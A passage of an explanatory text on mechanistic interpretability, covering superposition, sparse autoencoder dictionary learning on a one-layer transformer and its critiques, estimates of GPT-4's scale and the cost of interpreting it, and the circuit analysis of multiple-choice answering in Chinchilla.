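Superposition was easy to prevent in the toy models by penalizing the total activation of the middle layer, though this raised the loss. The increase could be large in a language model, because such models store information about many things that each come up less than once in a million words, and superposition may be how they fit it all in. One possible remedy was a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its neurons into blocks and runs only a few blocks at a time. It can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation, so it may have less need to overlap features.

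Searching for features after training leaves the model's performance intact but requires an enormous amount of computation. For a large language model, the researchers imagined having to break down a table of activations, covering millions of neurons and billions of tokens, into perhaps a thousand times as many features as neurons. They also would not know in advance how many features to look for.

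### Why Anthropic gave up on models without superposition

Anthropic had already tried to design more readable models. *Softmax Linear Units*, from June 2022, replaced the usual activation function in the MLPs with

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

Under this function, large activations suppress small ones. A feature that activates one neuron at strength 4 passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over four neurons at strength 1 shrinks to strength 0.25 on each. This should make the network more likely to give features their own neurons. The share of neurons that evaluators could read at a glance rose from about 35% to about 60% in models with up to 40 layers.

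However, the new function alone made models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller. The researchers restored the performance by adding a step that rescales each layer's activations, but they came to believe that this step worked partly by letting superposition back in. The function shrank features spread over many neurons, and the rescaling enlarged them again. The gain in readability was also much smaller in the largest model, with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, where 42% of neurons were readable compared with 33% in the ordinary version. The researchers later lost confidence in this measure, because a neuron can have one meaning when it is strongly active and several others when it is weakly active.

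By October 2023, Bricken and colleagues had tried stricter methods, including models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, because a feature can no longer be a combination of neurons, but individual neurons were still polysemantic.

They explained this with a model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. In the data, exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, is present at a time, and each determines a different next token. The loss is cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models, which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

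Suppose the neuron turns on only for A. The model then predicts A's token with certainty, and in the other three quarters of cases it has to spread its prediction evenly over three tokens:

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$$

If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always has two tokens left to choose from, and the loss is

$$\ln 2 \approx 0.7$$

Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though no features overlap as directions. This result depends on the loss, because both arrangements score 0.5 with squared error, which the toy models used. It also depends on neurons being scarce, because a model with a neuron for every feature could predict all four tokens perfectly. Bricken and colleagues expected the same trade-off in real models and concluded that changes to the architecture could not make a language model fully monosemantic. They instead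 used a sparse autoencoder to search for features after training.

### Superposition in real language models

The toy models proved that networks can use superposition, but not that language models do. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Their main evidence for a connection was that real networks also contain both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. The one-neuron calculation weakens this evidence by showing that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition.

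Gurnee and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to detect over 100 features of the text from the activations of a few neurons. In the early layers, many features, such as the phrase "social security", corresponded to small combinations of polysemantic neurons. The middle layers seemed to have dedicated neurons for broader properties, such as whether the text is Python code. The researchers could not prove that those neurons were monosemantic, since that would require ruling out everything else that might activate them. They also estimated that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses much more superposition than the rest, relying partly on the toy models to decide what to look for in the parameters.

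*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) adapted the toy model and found that when features overlap heavily, the loss falls in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions. Four families of open language models followed the same pattern. This supports superposition in the lists of numbers that models use to represent tokens. Some overlap is unavoidable there, because over 50,000 tokens share at most a few thousand dimensions. The result is weaker evidence about MLP neurons, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later challenged the view that neurons are a poor unit of analysis.

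If superposition is common, finding the features does not remove the interference between them. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that this interference is a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to explaining a whole model.

Researchers also could not use the toy models to work out how many features a model like GPT-4 holds. For a given sparsity, the number of features a network can store and recover grows at most in proportion to its dimensions. This limit rises steeply as features become rarer, and nobody had measured how rare a real model's features are. Elhage and colleagues did not know whether superposition would shrink or grow in larger models. They also had no settled definition of a feature. They preferred to define it as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but nobody could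 check this for most of the features in an existing model.

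## Dictionary learning on a one-layer transformer

Bricken and colleagues searched for features in a very small language model, a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. Elhage and colleagues had already explained a one-layer model without an MLP by rewriting its equations so that some of the hidden activations dropped out. The ReLU function in an MLP prevents this rewriting, so Bricken and colleagues described their transformer as, in some sense, "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand".

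The small size also had practical advantages. A small model probably has fewer features, so a small dictionary (the learned list of features) that takes little compute to train might cover most of them. The researchers could also train the model on 100 billion tokens, which they hoped would make its features cleaner. The step from the MLP to the output is nearly linear, so they could calculate how each feature changes the score of every token. They acknowledged that this near-linearity could make the results less likely to carry over to models with more layers.

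### The sparse autoencoder

Dictionary learning is the general name for breaking data down into sums of a few items from a learned list. A report from the AI safety company Conjecture, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, had shown that a very simple network could do this on toy data with known features. Bricken and colleagues used the same kind of network. It takes the list $x$ of 512 MLP activations at one token, computes how active each feature is, and rebuilds $x$ from those features:

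$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The first line is the encoder. Each row of $W_e$ detects one feature, and the bias $b_e$ sets how strong the match must be before the feature turns on. The second line is the decoder. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, and the decoder sums these directions, weighted by the activations in $f$. The list $b_d$ is a fixed baseline that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back.

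Training minimises the average over all inputs of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. Without this penalty, a dictionary of thousands of features could copy 512 numbers perfectly using almost any directions. The penalty trains the autoencoder to rebuild each input from only a few features. Every column of $W_d$ has length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

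The L1 penalty has a side effect. Suppose an input contains a single feature with strength $a$. The autoencoder then does best by choosing the $f$ that minimises $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is

$$f = a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}$$

or zero if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. Activations therefore come out too low, and the weakest ones disappear. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the researchers wrote that this shrinkage was probably part of the reason why their reconstructions had lost some of the layer's contribution to prediction quality.

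Bricken and colleagues tried several more powerful methods before settling on a sparse autoencoder, partly because it could handle billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the transformer itself cannot access. No known algorithm finds the exact sparse solution efficiently, so the transformer is certainly not finding it. A sparse autoencoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as one at picking out features.

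The researchers ran the transformer on 40 million passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, and recorded the neurons' activations at 250 tokens in each. They trained each autoencoder on the activations from 8 billion of these tokens. The dictionaries ranged from 512 features, the same as the number of neurons, to 131,072, or 256 times as many. Most of the analysis concerns a dictionary with 4,096 features.

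During training, some features stopped activating altogether. The researchers restarted these dead features four times, after 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of the one million training steps:

1. They listed the features that had not been active in the last 12,500 steps.
2. They measured the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 inputs and drew one input for each dead feature, with a probability proportional to the square of the loss.
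3. They pointed the feature's decoder direction at that input. They pointed its encoder weights the same way, at a fifth of the usual length, and set its bias to zero.

A restarted feature thus began with an input that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. It responded only weakly at first, so it did not disturb the other features much. In the finished dictionary of 4,096 features, 168 never activated on 100 million tokens, and another 292 activated on fewer than one token in a million. The researchers excluded both groups from their later measurements.

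### A feature for Arabic script

One feature responds to Arabic script. It is easy to test because a computer can recognise Arabic characters without human judgement. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active. Arabic's share is 25% among tokens where the feature is barely active and 98% among those where its activation is above 5.

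The feature also does not activate on some Arabic text, including several examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", where a different Arabic feature is active instead. Across 40 million tokens, the first feature's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with an automatic score for Arabic script.

To find out what the feature does to predictions, Bricken and colleagues multiplied its direction by the weights that lead from the MLP to the output. Most tokens got a score change near zero, while a small, separate group got a large increase. That group consisted of Arabic characters and the fragments that the model uses to spell them. The researchers then confirmed the effect in two experiments:

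- **Removing the feature.** They subtracted its contribution from the MLP activations and ran the rest of the model. The correct Arabic tokens became less likely. The few tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that other scripts also use.
- **Forcing it on.** They gave the model the text "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10" and held the feature at the highest value they had observed. The model then generated Arabic script instead of continuing to count.

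The autoencoder had no information about the model's predictions during training, so these effects are good evidence that the model uses the feature and that the feature is more than a pattern in the text.

Reading neurons one at a time would not have revealed this feature. When the researchers looked at the 20 examples that activated each neuron most strongly, they found Arabic script in only one example, for one neuron. The feature's direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the neuron most similar to it responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

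The researchers ran similar tests on features for Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. They said they had picked all four features because they were easy to check. A feature for text about fantasy games, for example, has no such simple test.

### Scores for features and neurons

To judge more typical features, one of the researchers scored a random sample of 162 features and neurons for interpretability, without knowing which were which. The examples covered the whole range of activation strengths, not only the strongest ones as in *Softmax Linear Units*. The median score, out of 14, was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant the researcher could not form a hypothesis about the neuron. The difference is large, but the sample was small and only one person did the scoring.

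For a larger sample, Bricken and colleagues used automated interpretability, in which one AI model proposes and scores explanations of parts of another. Anthropic's model Claude 2 read up to 49 examples for a feature and wrote a short explanation. In a separate session, it used only that explanation to predict the feature's activations on about 60 new examples. Its predictions were clearly better for features than for neurons. Claude also used the explanation to judge which tokens a feature would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

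As a control, the researchers shuffled the numbers within each of the transformer's weight matrices, which destroyed everything it had learned, and trained a new autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Human scores were still higher for the trained model's features, but the median automated score for predicting activations was higher for the shuffled model's features.

This happened because many of the shuffled model's features each responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature", which made them trivial to describe and predict. Among the remaining features, the trained model's scored higher, and the shuffled model's did about as badly as neurons. The test on likely next tokens also separated the two models, since the shuffled model's features scored no better than chance. A high automated score on activations therefore shows that a feature is easy to describe, but not that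 the model learned it.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison between trained and random models on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings the automated scores for trained and random models were similar, and the gap was narrower in the larger models. But features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models still responded to only one token or a few.

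*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. Some of the autoencoders had feature directions that stayed at or near random values throughout training. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and did equally well when their features were used to edit the model's knowledge. The paper also tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four modern designs recovered only 7–9% of these features, nearly all of them common ones, even though the reconstructions captured 71% of the variation in the data.

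These results weaken the evidence from average scores, including those of Bricken and colleagues. They weaken the case for the Arabic script feature less, because it rests on a definition of Arabic script that is independent of the autoencoder. But Bricken's team tested only four features that thoroughly.

### How much of the layer the features explained

Even if every feature were readable, the dictionary could still leave out much of what the MLP does. Bricken and colleagues measured this by replacing the MLP activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and checking how well the model still predicted text:

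$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{reconstruction}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{original}}$ is the loss of the intact model, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss when all MLP activations are set to zero. The dictionary with 4,096 features recovered 79% of the difference between these losses, and the one with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%.

The researchers advised readers to take these numbers "with a significant grain of salt". They expected a long tail of rare features, so that each further percentage point of loss recovered would take more features than the last. Recovering 79% of the loss therefore does not mean finding 79% of the features. The 79% also includes contributions from features that nobody could interpret and from weak activations that may mix several meanings.

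In an appendix they called the percentage an overestimate, because a model with its MLP set to zero is an especially bad baseline. They had also trained transformers from scratch with a much smaller MLP, and these reached similarly high percentages. This last result is probably the most serious objection, because it means much of the MLP's contribution is easy to reproduce without capturing the details of what the layer does.

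The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda repeated the experiment on another one-layer model and described the results in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*. His figures give an idea of how much the baseline matters. His autoencoder recovered 92% of the loss, but replacing every activation with its average, which removes all information about the text, already recovered 25%. Measured from that fairer baseline, the result is

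$$\frac{0.92 - 0.25}{1 - 0.25} \approx 89\%$$

The correction is small here, so the choice between zero and the average is not the main problem. A stricter test would replace the activations with ones that a language model predicts from the written explanations, but Bricken and colleagues considered this too expensive. They still thought 79% measured something real, because removing individual features harmed the predictions one would expect from their explanations.

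### Similar features in separately trained models

If features are real properties of what a model learns, a second model trained on the same text should have similar ones. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer that differed only in its random starting parameters, then trained a separate dictionary on it. They matched each feature in the first model to the feature in the second whose activations correlated with it most closely. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. For the Arabic script feature, the correlation was 0.91.

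Matching features agreed less well in their effects on the output. The two features in one pair both respond to "pone", an abbreviation of the journal name PLOS ONE in citations, and predict the full stop that follows. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects across all tokens were negatively correlated. The full stop was the only token whose score both features raised strongly, and the researchers attributed the small effects on all other tokens to interference.

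They took the matches as evidence that the features were more than artefacts of the autoencoder, although they noted that comparing two models with the same design and data is the weakest possible test. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found disagreement even within a single model. They trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and just 30% of the features were shared across runs. Autoencoders with ReLU and an L1 penalty, the type used in 2023, were more consistent than a newer design that keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations.

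*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. In its experiments, the features that reappeared from run to run carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The other features had little effect individually. Together they covered the same few dimensions in every run, but each autoencoder divided those dimensions differently. Two runs can therefore share the important features even if most of their features differ.

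### Feature splitting

The features found also depend on the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64 text in a dictionary of 512 features, three in one of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384. They called this feature splitting.

Of the three base64 features, one responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to strings that encoded ordinary text. The digit feature predicted that the next token would not be a digit, because the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token. The researchers understood the third feature only after decoding the strings that activated it. They had not expected a one-layer model to distinguish between kinds of base64.

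Other features split by topic. The smallest dictionary had a feature for "the" in mathematical writing, which raised the probability of words like "denominator". A larger one had a separate feature for "the" in texts about machine learning, which raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier". One of the large dictionaries had over a hundred features for "the" in different contexts. Features sometimes merged as well as split, so they did not form a simple tree.

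The researchers conjectured that there is an ideal set of features, which an unlimited dictionary would find and smaller dictionaries summarise more coarsely. Anthropic compared dictionary size to a knob that sets the resolution at which one sees the model. The researchers kept finding new and rarer features even with the largest dictionaries, so they never reached a complete set. They also considered that some features might form continuous families, in which case there would be no correct number of features, just as there is no definite number of colours in a colour gradient.

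There is a further problem, which is that the L1 penalty rewards some splits whether or not the model makes the same distinction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, analyses a case with two perpendicular directions of length 1, $w_1$ and $w_2$, where the second feature only ever occurs together with the first. Suppose that $w_1$ stands for Arabic script and $w_2$ for the prefix "al-". On that prefix the activation is $w_1 + w_2$, and two dictionaries can reconstruct it perfectly:

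| Dictionary | Active features on "al-" | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ and $w_2$ | Both, at strength 1 | $2\lambda$ |
| $w_1$ and $(w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt{2}$ | Only the second, at strength $\sqrt{2}$ | $1.41\lambda$ |

On all other Arabic text the two dictionaries do equally well, so training favours the second one, in which the general Arabic feature does not fire on "al-". *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes this effect, known as feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire in cases covered by a more specialised one. Absorption may explain why the real Arabic script feature missed that prefix. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a more general condition, that dictionary learning reliably recovers features when turning one off does not restrict the values the others can take. The Arabic example does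 not meet this condition, because turning off Arabic script also rules out "al-".

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) directly tested the idea of an ideal set of features in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If a feature improved the reconstruction, it captured information the smaller dictionary had missed. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, so small dictionaries are incomplete.

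Larger dictionaries had the opposite problem, because some of their features were combinations of simpler ones. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a large dictionary, a feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the directions, so the larger dictionary's features were not just combinations of these parts, but the study found no dictionary size that gave a complete list of indivisible features. The number of features found in a model therefore depends as much on the autoencoder's settings as on the model.

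### Results on other small models

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published similar work, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), a few weeks before Anthropic. A member of that team wrote in *Comparing Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning to Ours* that both groups had followed Conjecture's report and were pleasantly surprised to learn of each other. The main difference was that Cunningham and colleagues mostly studied the residual stream, in models with several layers. These were Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have about 70 million and 410 million parameters. They also used the same weights for the encoder and the decoder.

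Their features got higher automated scores than individual dimensions of the residual stream, random directions, and directions from two standard statistical methods. The advantage was large in the early layers of Pythia-70M and almost disappeared in the last one. The scores were modest in absolute terms, ranging from −0.11 to 0.57 for the first five features in one dictionary, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

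Individual features again had sensible effects. One was active only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the score of the "s" that follows in words like "let's". Cunningham and colleagues also returned to the task of choosing between two names. They ran Pythia-410M on a sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", then patched feature activations from that run into the original run. They needed fewer features, and smaller changes overall, to make the model's predictions match those for the "Vanessa" sentence than they did with principal component analysis, one of the two statistical methods.

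The reconstructions lost a lot of information, however. Replacing the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25. The method also worked poorly on MLP layers, where so many features died that in some dictionaries fewer than half were active enough to score. When the researchers varied the strength of the L1 penalty, sparsity traded off smoothly against accuracy, and no setting stood out as the right one. They saw this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into features.

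Nanda's replication used a one-layer model with 2,048 neurons and a dictionary of 16,384 features, which took about 12 hours to train on one GPU. Around 60% of the features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000 and seemed to mean nothing. Removing all of them reduced the loss recovered only from 92% to 91%. Nanda could interpret six of the first eight he looked at among the other features, about 92% of which were spread over many neurons.

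Nearly all of these rare features had encoder weights pointing in the same direction, and on one input 95% of them were active. An autoencoder trained with a different random seed learned the same direction, which suggested that it reflected something in the model. Nanda looked at the texts that activated these features most strongly and at the features' effects on the output, but could not work out what the direction meant. When he trained an autoencoder that could not use this direction, a new cluster formed around another one. One reader suggested that the rare features were dying and had all converged on a direction that kept them inactive.

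Anthropic came to a similar conclusion in February 2024. The rare features put almost all their encoder weight on a few neurons that are weakly active on nearly all text. Subtracting the baseline $b_d$ gives these neurons a steady non-zero value, so a feature's weights on them can keep it below its activation threshold. On this account, the L1 penalty suppressed features before they learned a useful direction, and the direction they shared had no meaning. The wasted features were still a serious obstacle because the researchers wanted to apply the method to frontier models, where autoencoders would be very expensive to train even if every feature were useful.

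## How far these results stood from GPT-4

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gives very little information about the model itself. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on public and licensed data, then adjusted it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The company withheld the model's size, architectural details, hardware, training compute and the make-up of the data, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. The report's graph of predicted performance gives computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers cannot work out the absolute amount.

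### Outside estimates of GPT-4's size

In June 2023 George Hotz, the founder of a self-driving company, said that GPT-4 consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. The next month the research firm SemiAnalysis published a report for paying subscribers, and its details soon leaked. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) lists about 1.8 trillion parameters, 120 layers and 13 trillion tokens of training data. Both accounts describe GPT-4 as a mixture-of-experts model, but Hotz said it had eight experts, or blocks of neurons, while SemiAnalysis reported 16 with 111 billion parameters each, two of which process any given token.

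The two totals nearly agree, but they may come from the same rumour. A co-founder of the software library PyTorch wrote that he might have heard the same figures as Hotz, and that people shared such information privately.

To generate each token, a model without experts has to load every parameter from memory. In the free part of their SemiAnalysis report, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, Patel and Wong (2023) calculated that a server with eight of Nvidia's newest chips could not do this for a trillion parameters at 33 tokens per second, a speed that would suit even fast readers. Yet OpenAI was serving GPT-4 cheaply at human reading speed on older chips. If GPT-4 has more than a trillion parameters, as Patel and Wong's sources told them, it must use only some of them for each token.

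Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates GPT-4's training compute at $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Epoch AI based the figure on training hardware and training time, and labels it "low-precision". The leaked figures allow a rough check. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, and GPT-4 reportedly uses about 280 billion parameters per token, counting two experts and the attention parameters that all tokens share:

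$$6 \times (2.8 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.3 \times 10^{13}) \approx 2.2 \times 10^{25}$$

This is very close to Epoch AI's figure. The two estimates may not be independent, though, because OpenAI did not disclose the hardware either.

GPT-4's parameter count was still an outside estimate in December 2024, when Erdil (2024) used 1.8 trillion in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* and noted that the leading companies did not release architectural details.

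### The models side by side

The table compares GPT-4 with four models that researchers had studied by the end of 2023. GPT-2 XL is the largest version of GPT-2, and Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Training compute (FLOP) | What researchers had explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer | About 0.2 million, without vocabulary tables | 1 | About $10^{17}$ | Features that recover 79% of the loss, four of them tested in depth |
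| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 12 | $10^{19}$ to $2 \times 10^{20}$ | Circuits for a few narrow tasks, such as choosing between two names |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 48 | $10^{20}$ to $3 \times 10^{21}$ | The main stages of recalling a fact; short machine-written labels for neurons |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 80 | About $6 \times 10^{23}$ | The last steps of picking a letter in multiple-choice questions |
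| GPT-4 | About 1.8 trillion (leaked) | 120 (leaked) | About $2 \times 10^{25}$ (estimated) | No published circuit |

Several of these entries are calculations. Bricken and colleagues' one-layer transformer has a residual stream of width 128 and an MLP of width 512, which implies about 131,000 parameters in the MLP and about 66,000 in an attention layer of the usual shape. OpenAI did not publish GPT-2's training compute, and outside guesses at how much text it processed range from 15 billion to 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla's compute figure is calculated from its 1.4 trillion training tokens.

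The ratio of parameters between GPT-4 and GPT-2 small is

$$\frac{1.8 \times 10^{12}}{1.17 \times 10^{8}} \approx 15{,}000$$

By the same calculation, GPT-4 has about 1,200 times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL and 26 times as many as Chinchilla. It has about nine million times as many as the one-layer transformer, though counting the parameters for a vocabulary of GPT-2's size would lower that ratio to a few hundred thousand at most. GPT-4 used about 36 times as much training compute as Chinchilla and between 100,000 and two million times as much as GPT-2 small. Even if the leaked figures were off by a factor of two, GPT-4 would still be thousands of times larger than the model with the best-known circuit.

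### Why parameters are a poor measure

Researchers who look for circuits examine components such as attention heads rather than individual parameters. Chinchilla has 36 times as many attention heads as GPT-2 small (5,120) but about 600 times as many parameters, because most of the growth makes each component wider instead of adding new ones. Chinchilla is therefore much closer to GPT-2 small than the parameter counts suggest when the task is to trace which heads matter, though the extra width makes a great deal of difference to working out what each head or neuron represents.

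Parameter count is also a poor guide to what a model can do. Erdil estimated that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, had around 200 billion parameters, and that the original GPT-4 was several times larger. The open model Llama 3.3 had 70 billion, the same as Chinchilla, but outperformed the original GPT-4 on a range of benchmarks. Companies had learned to train smaller models on more text and to have them imitate larger ones. If the difficulty of explaining a model depends on what it has learned, two models with 70 billion parameters may differ greatly in how hard they are to explain.

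Training compute tracks this growth in ability somewhat better, and by that measure GPT-4 is now far from the frontier, so even researchers who fully explained it would still be behind. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, a 2025 model from xAI, was trained with $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, about 22 times as much as GPT-4. In December 2025 the largest data center could have completed more than 20 training runs of GPT-4's size each month, according to *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025).

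Three other measures are more informative about the distance from GPT-4 in 2023: how much of a model's behaviour the explanations covered, how difficult the explained tasks were, and what resources the tools would need on a larger model.

### Behaviours covered and their difficulty

The known circuits certainly explained only a tiny share of GPT-2 small's behaviour. They covered sentences from a handful of templates, while the model can continue almost any English text. Nobody could measure the share, because there is no list of everything a language model does. For the one-layer transformer, the 79% of the loss recovered was closer to a measure of coverage, but it overstates how much was explained. A stricter measure would be the size of the smallest model that predicts text as well as the explanation does. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knew, nobody had explained any of GPT-4's behaviour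 in this way.

The explained tasks were also very easy. Each had a one-token answer, and a person could write a simple procedure that produced it. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 solved 92% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems and 67% of a set of Python programming tasks. It worked through the mathematics problems in written steps, so a single answer could take dozens of tokens or more. A circuit for one token would explain only a small part of that answer. For many of GPT-4's abilities, such as writing an essay for the bar exam, nobody has a simple procedure to compare the model with.

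Small models cannot do some tasks at all, such as answering multiple-choice questions, so researchers cannot study those tasks in them. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested three sizes of Chinchilla on MMLU, a benchmark of roughly 16,000 questions with four options each. The versions with one billion and seven billion parameters picked the right letter 25% and 26% of the time, no better than guessing. The version with 70 billion was right 68% of the time, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

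### The cost of an autoencoder

When Bricken and colleagues discussed applying their method to frontier models, they gave the example of an autoencoder with 100 times as many features as neurons, for a single MLP layer of 10,000 neurons. It would have a million features. The encoder needs one number for each pair of a neuron and a feature, and so does the decoder:

$$2 \times 10{,}000 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 2 \times 10^{10}$$

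That is 20 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as in all of GPT-2 XL, to describe one layer of one model.

More generally, an autoencoder with $k$ features per neuron has about $2kn^2$ parameters for a layer of $n$ neurons. If the residual stream is a quarter as wide as the MLP, as in the one-layer transformer, the MLP layer itself has $n^2/2$. The autoencoder is then larger than the layer by a factor of

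$$\frac{2kn^2}{n^2/2} = 4k$$

For $k = 100$, the dictionary is 400 times as large as the layer it describes, whatever the layer's width. Even at the smallest scale, the 4,096-feature dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely has about 4.2 million parameters, 32 times as many as the MLP. Their largest dictionary has about 134 million, more than GPT-2 small. Such ratios are practical when the model is tiny.

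The training data adds to the cost. Many features are probably so rare that an autoencoder would have to process a substantial fraction of the original model's training text to learn them. Suppose that each of GPT-4's 120 layers needed an autoencoder with 20 billion parameters, and that each autoencoder trained on a tenth of the reported 13 trillion tokens. The total would be

$$120 \times 6 \times (2 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.3 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.9 \times 10^{25}$$

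or about as much computation as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Using all the tokens would cost nearly ten times as much. This is only an illustration, since OpenAI has not disclosed how wide GPT-4's layers are, and more efficient autoencoders would lower the bill. It does agree with the expectation of Bricken and colleagues that training the autoencoder could cost more than training the original model. They also did not know how many features per neuron a larger model would need, so they could not say whether a factor of 100 was too high or too low.

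Lieberum and colleagues also needed many months of manual work to study one ability in Chinchilla. Nanda, who took part in the project, called it a "slog" and said the infrastructure for such a large model had been very troublesome.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

The Chinchilla study, which Google DeepMind published in July 2023, was that year's most direct test of whether circuit analysis works on a large model. Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla finds the letter that goes with the right answer once it has identified that answer's text, not how it knows which answer is right. Only the largest Chinchilla could match answers to letters, even on artificial questions that merely asked which option matched a given word. The task is simple to describe, so the researchers suspected that the smaller models failed because multiple-choice questions were rare in the training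 data, not because the task is inherently difficult.

They began with logit attribution, which measures how much each component directly contributes to the score of each possible answer. Because the residual stream is a running sum, a component with output $f$ contributes

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\text{RMS}}\, W_U f$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the residual stream into token scores, and RMS is a scaling factor that the researchers held fixed. One run of the model gives this number for all 5,200 heads and MLPs, so the method takes far less compute than ACDC's edge-by-edge search. To focus on the choice of letter, the researchers subtracted the average contribution to A, B, C and D. They found that 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect.

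Next they used activation patching to check this result. They ran the model on one question and replaced the outputs of all 45 components with their outputs from a question that had a different correct answer. The model then mostly gave the letter that was correct for the other question. Patching single components gave less clear results. The two with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects when their influence on later components was included, and the researchers could not explain why. They suspected that backup heads like those in the name-choosing circuit of GPT-2 small might be distorting some of the measurements.

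Looking at where the 32 heads attend, they sorted them into four rough groups. Some heads attended evenly to all four letters, some mostly to one fixed letter, and some to the last few tokens, where they seemed to amplify information that was already there. The most interesting group was the "correct letter" heads. Suppose the right answer to a question is C. The computation then appears to go as follows:

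1. Other heads, which the researchers called content gatherers, move information from the text of answer C to the final token.
2. A correct letter head uses this information to form a query that roughly means "the third item in the list".
3. The query matches the key at the letter C, so the head attends there.
4. The head copies "C" into the output.

The head needs the position in the list because the letter C comes before its answer text, so the representation of the letter cannot contain anything about that answer.

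The queries and keys of these heads were simple. After subtracting their averages, the researchers could compress them to three dimensions without harming the heads' performance on the benchmark. In one head, the keys for the four letters formed four tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries for each right answer pointed towards the matching corner.

### Where the Chinchilla account broke down

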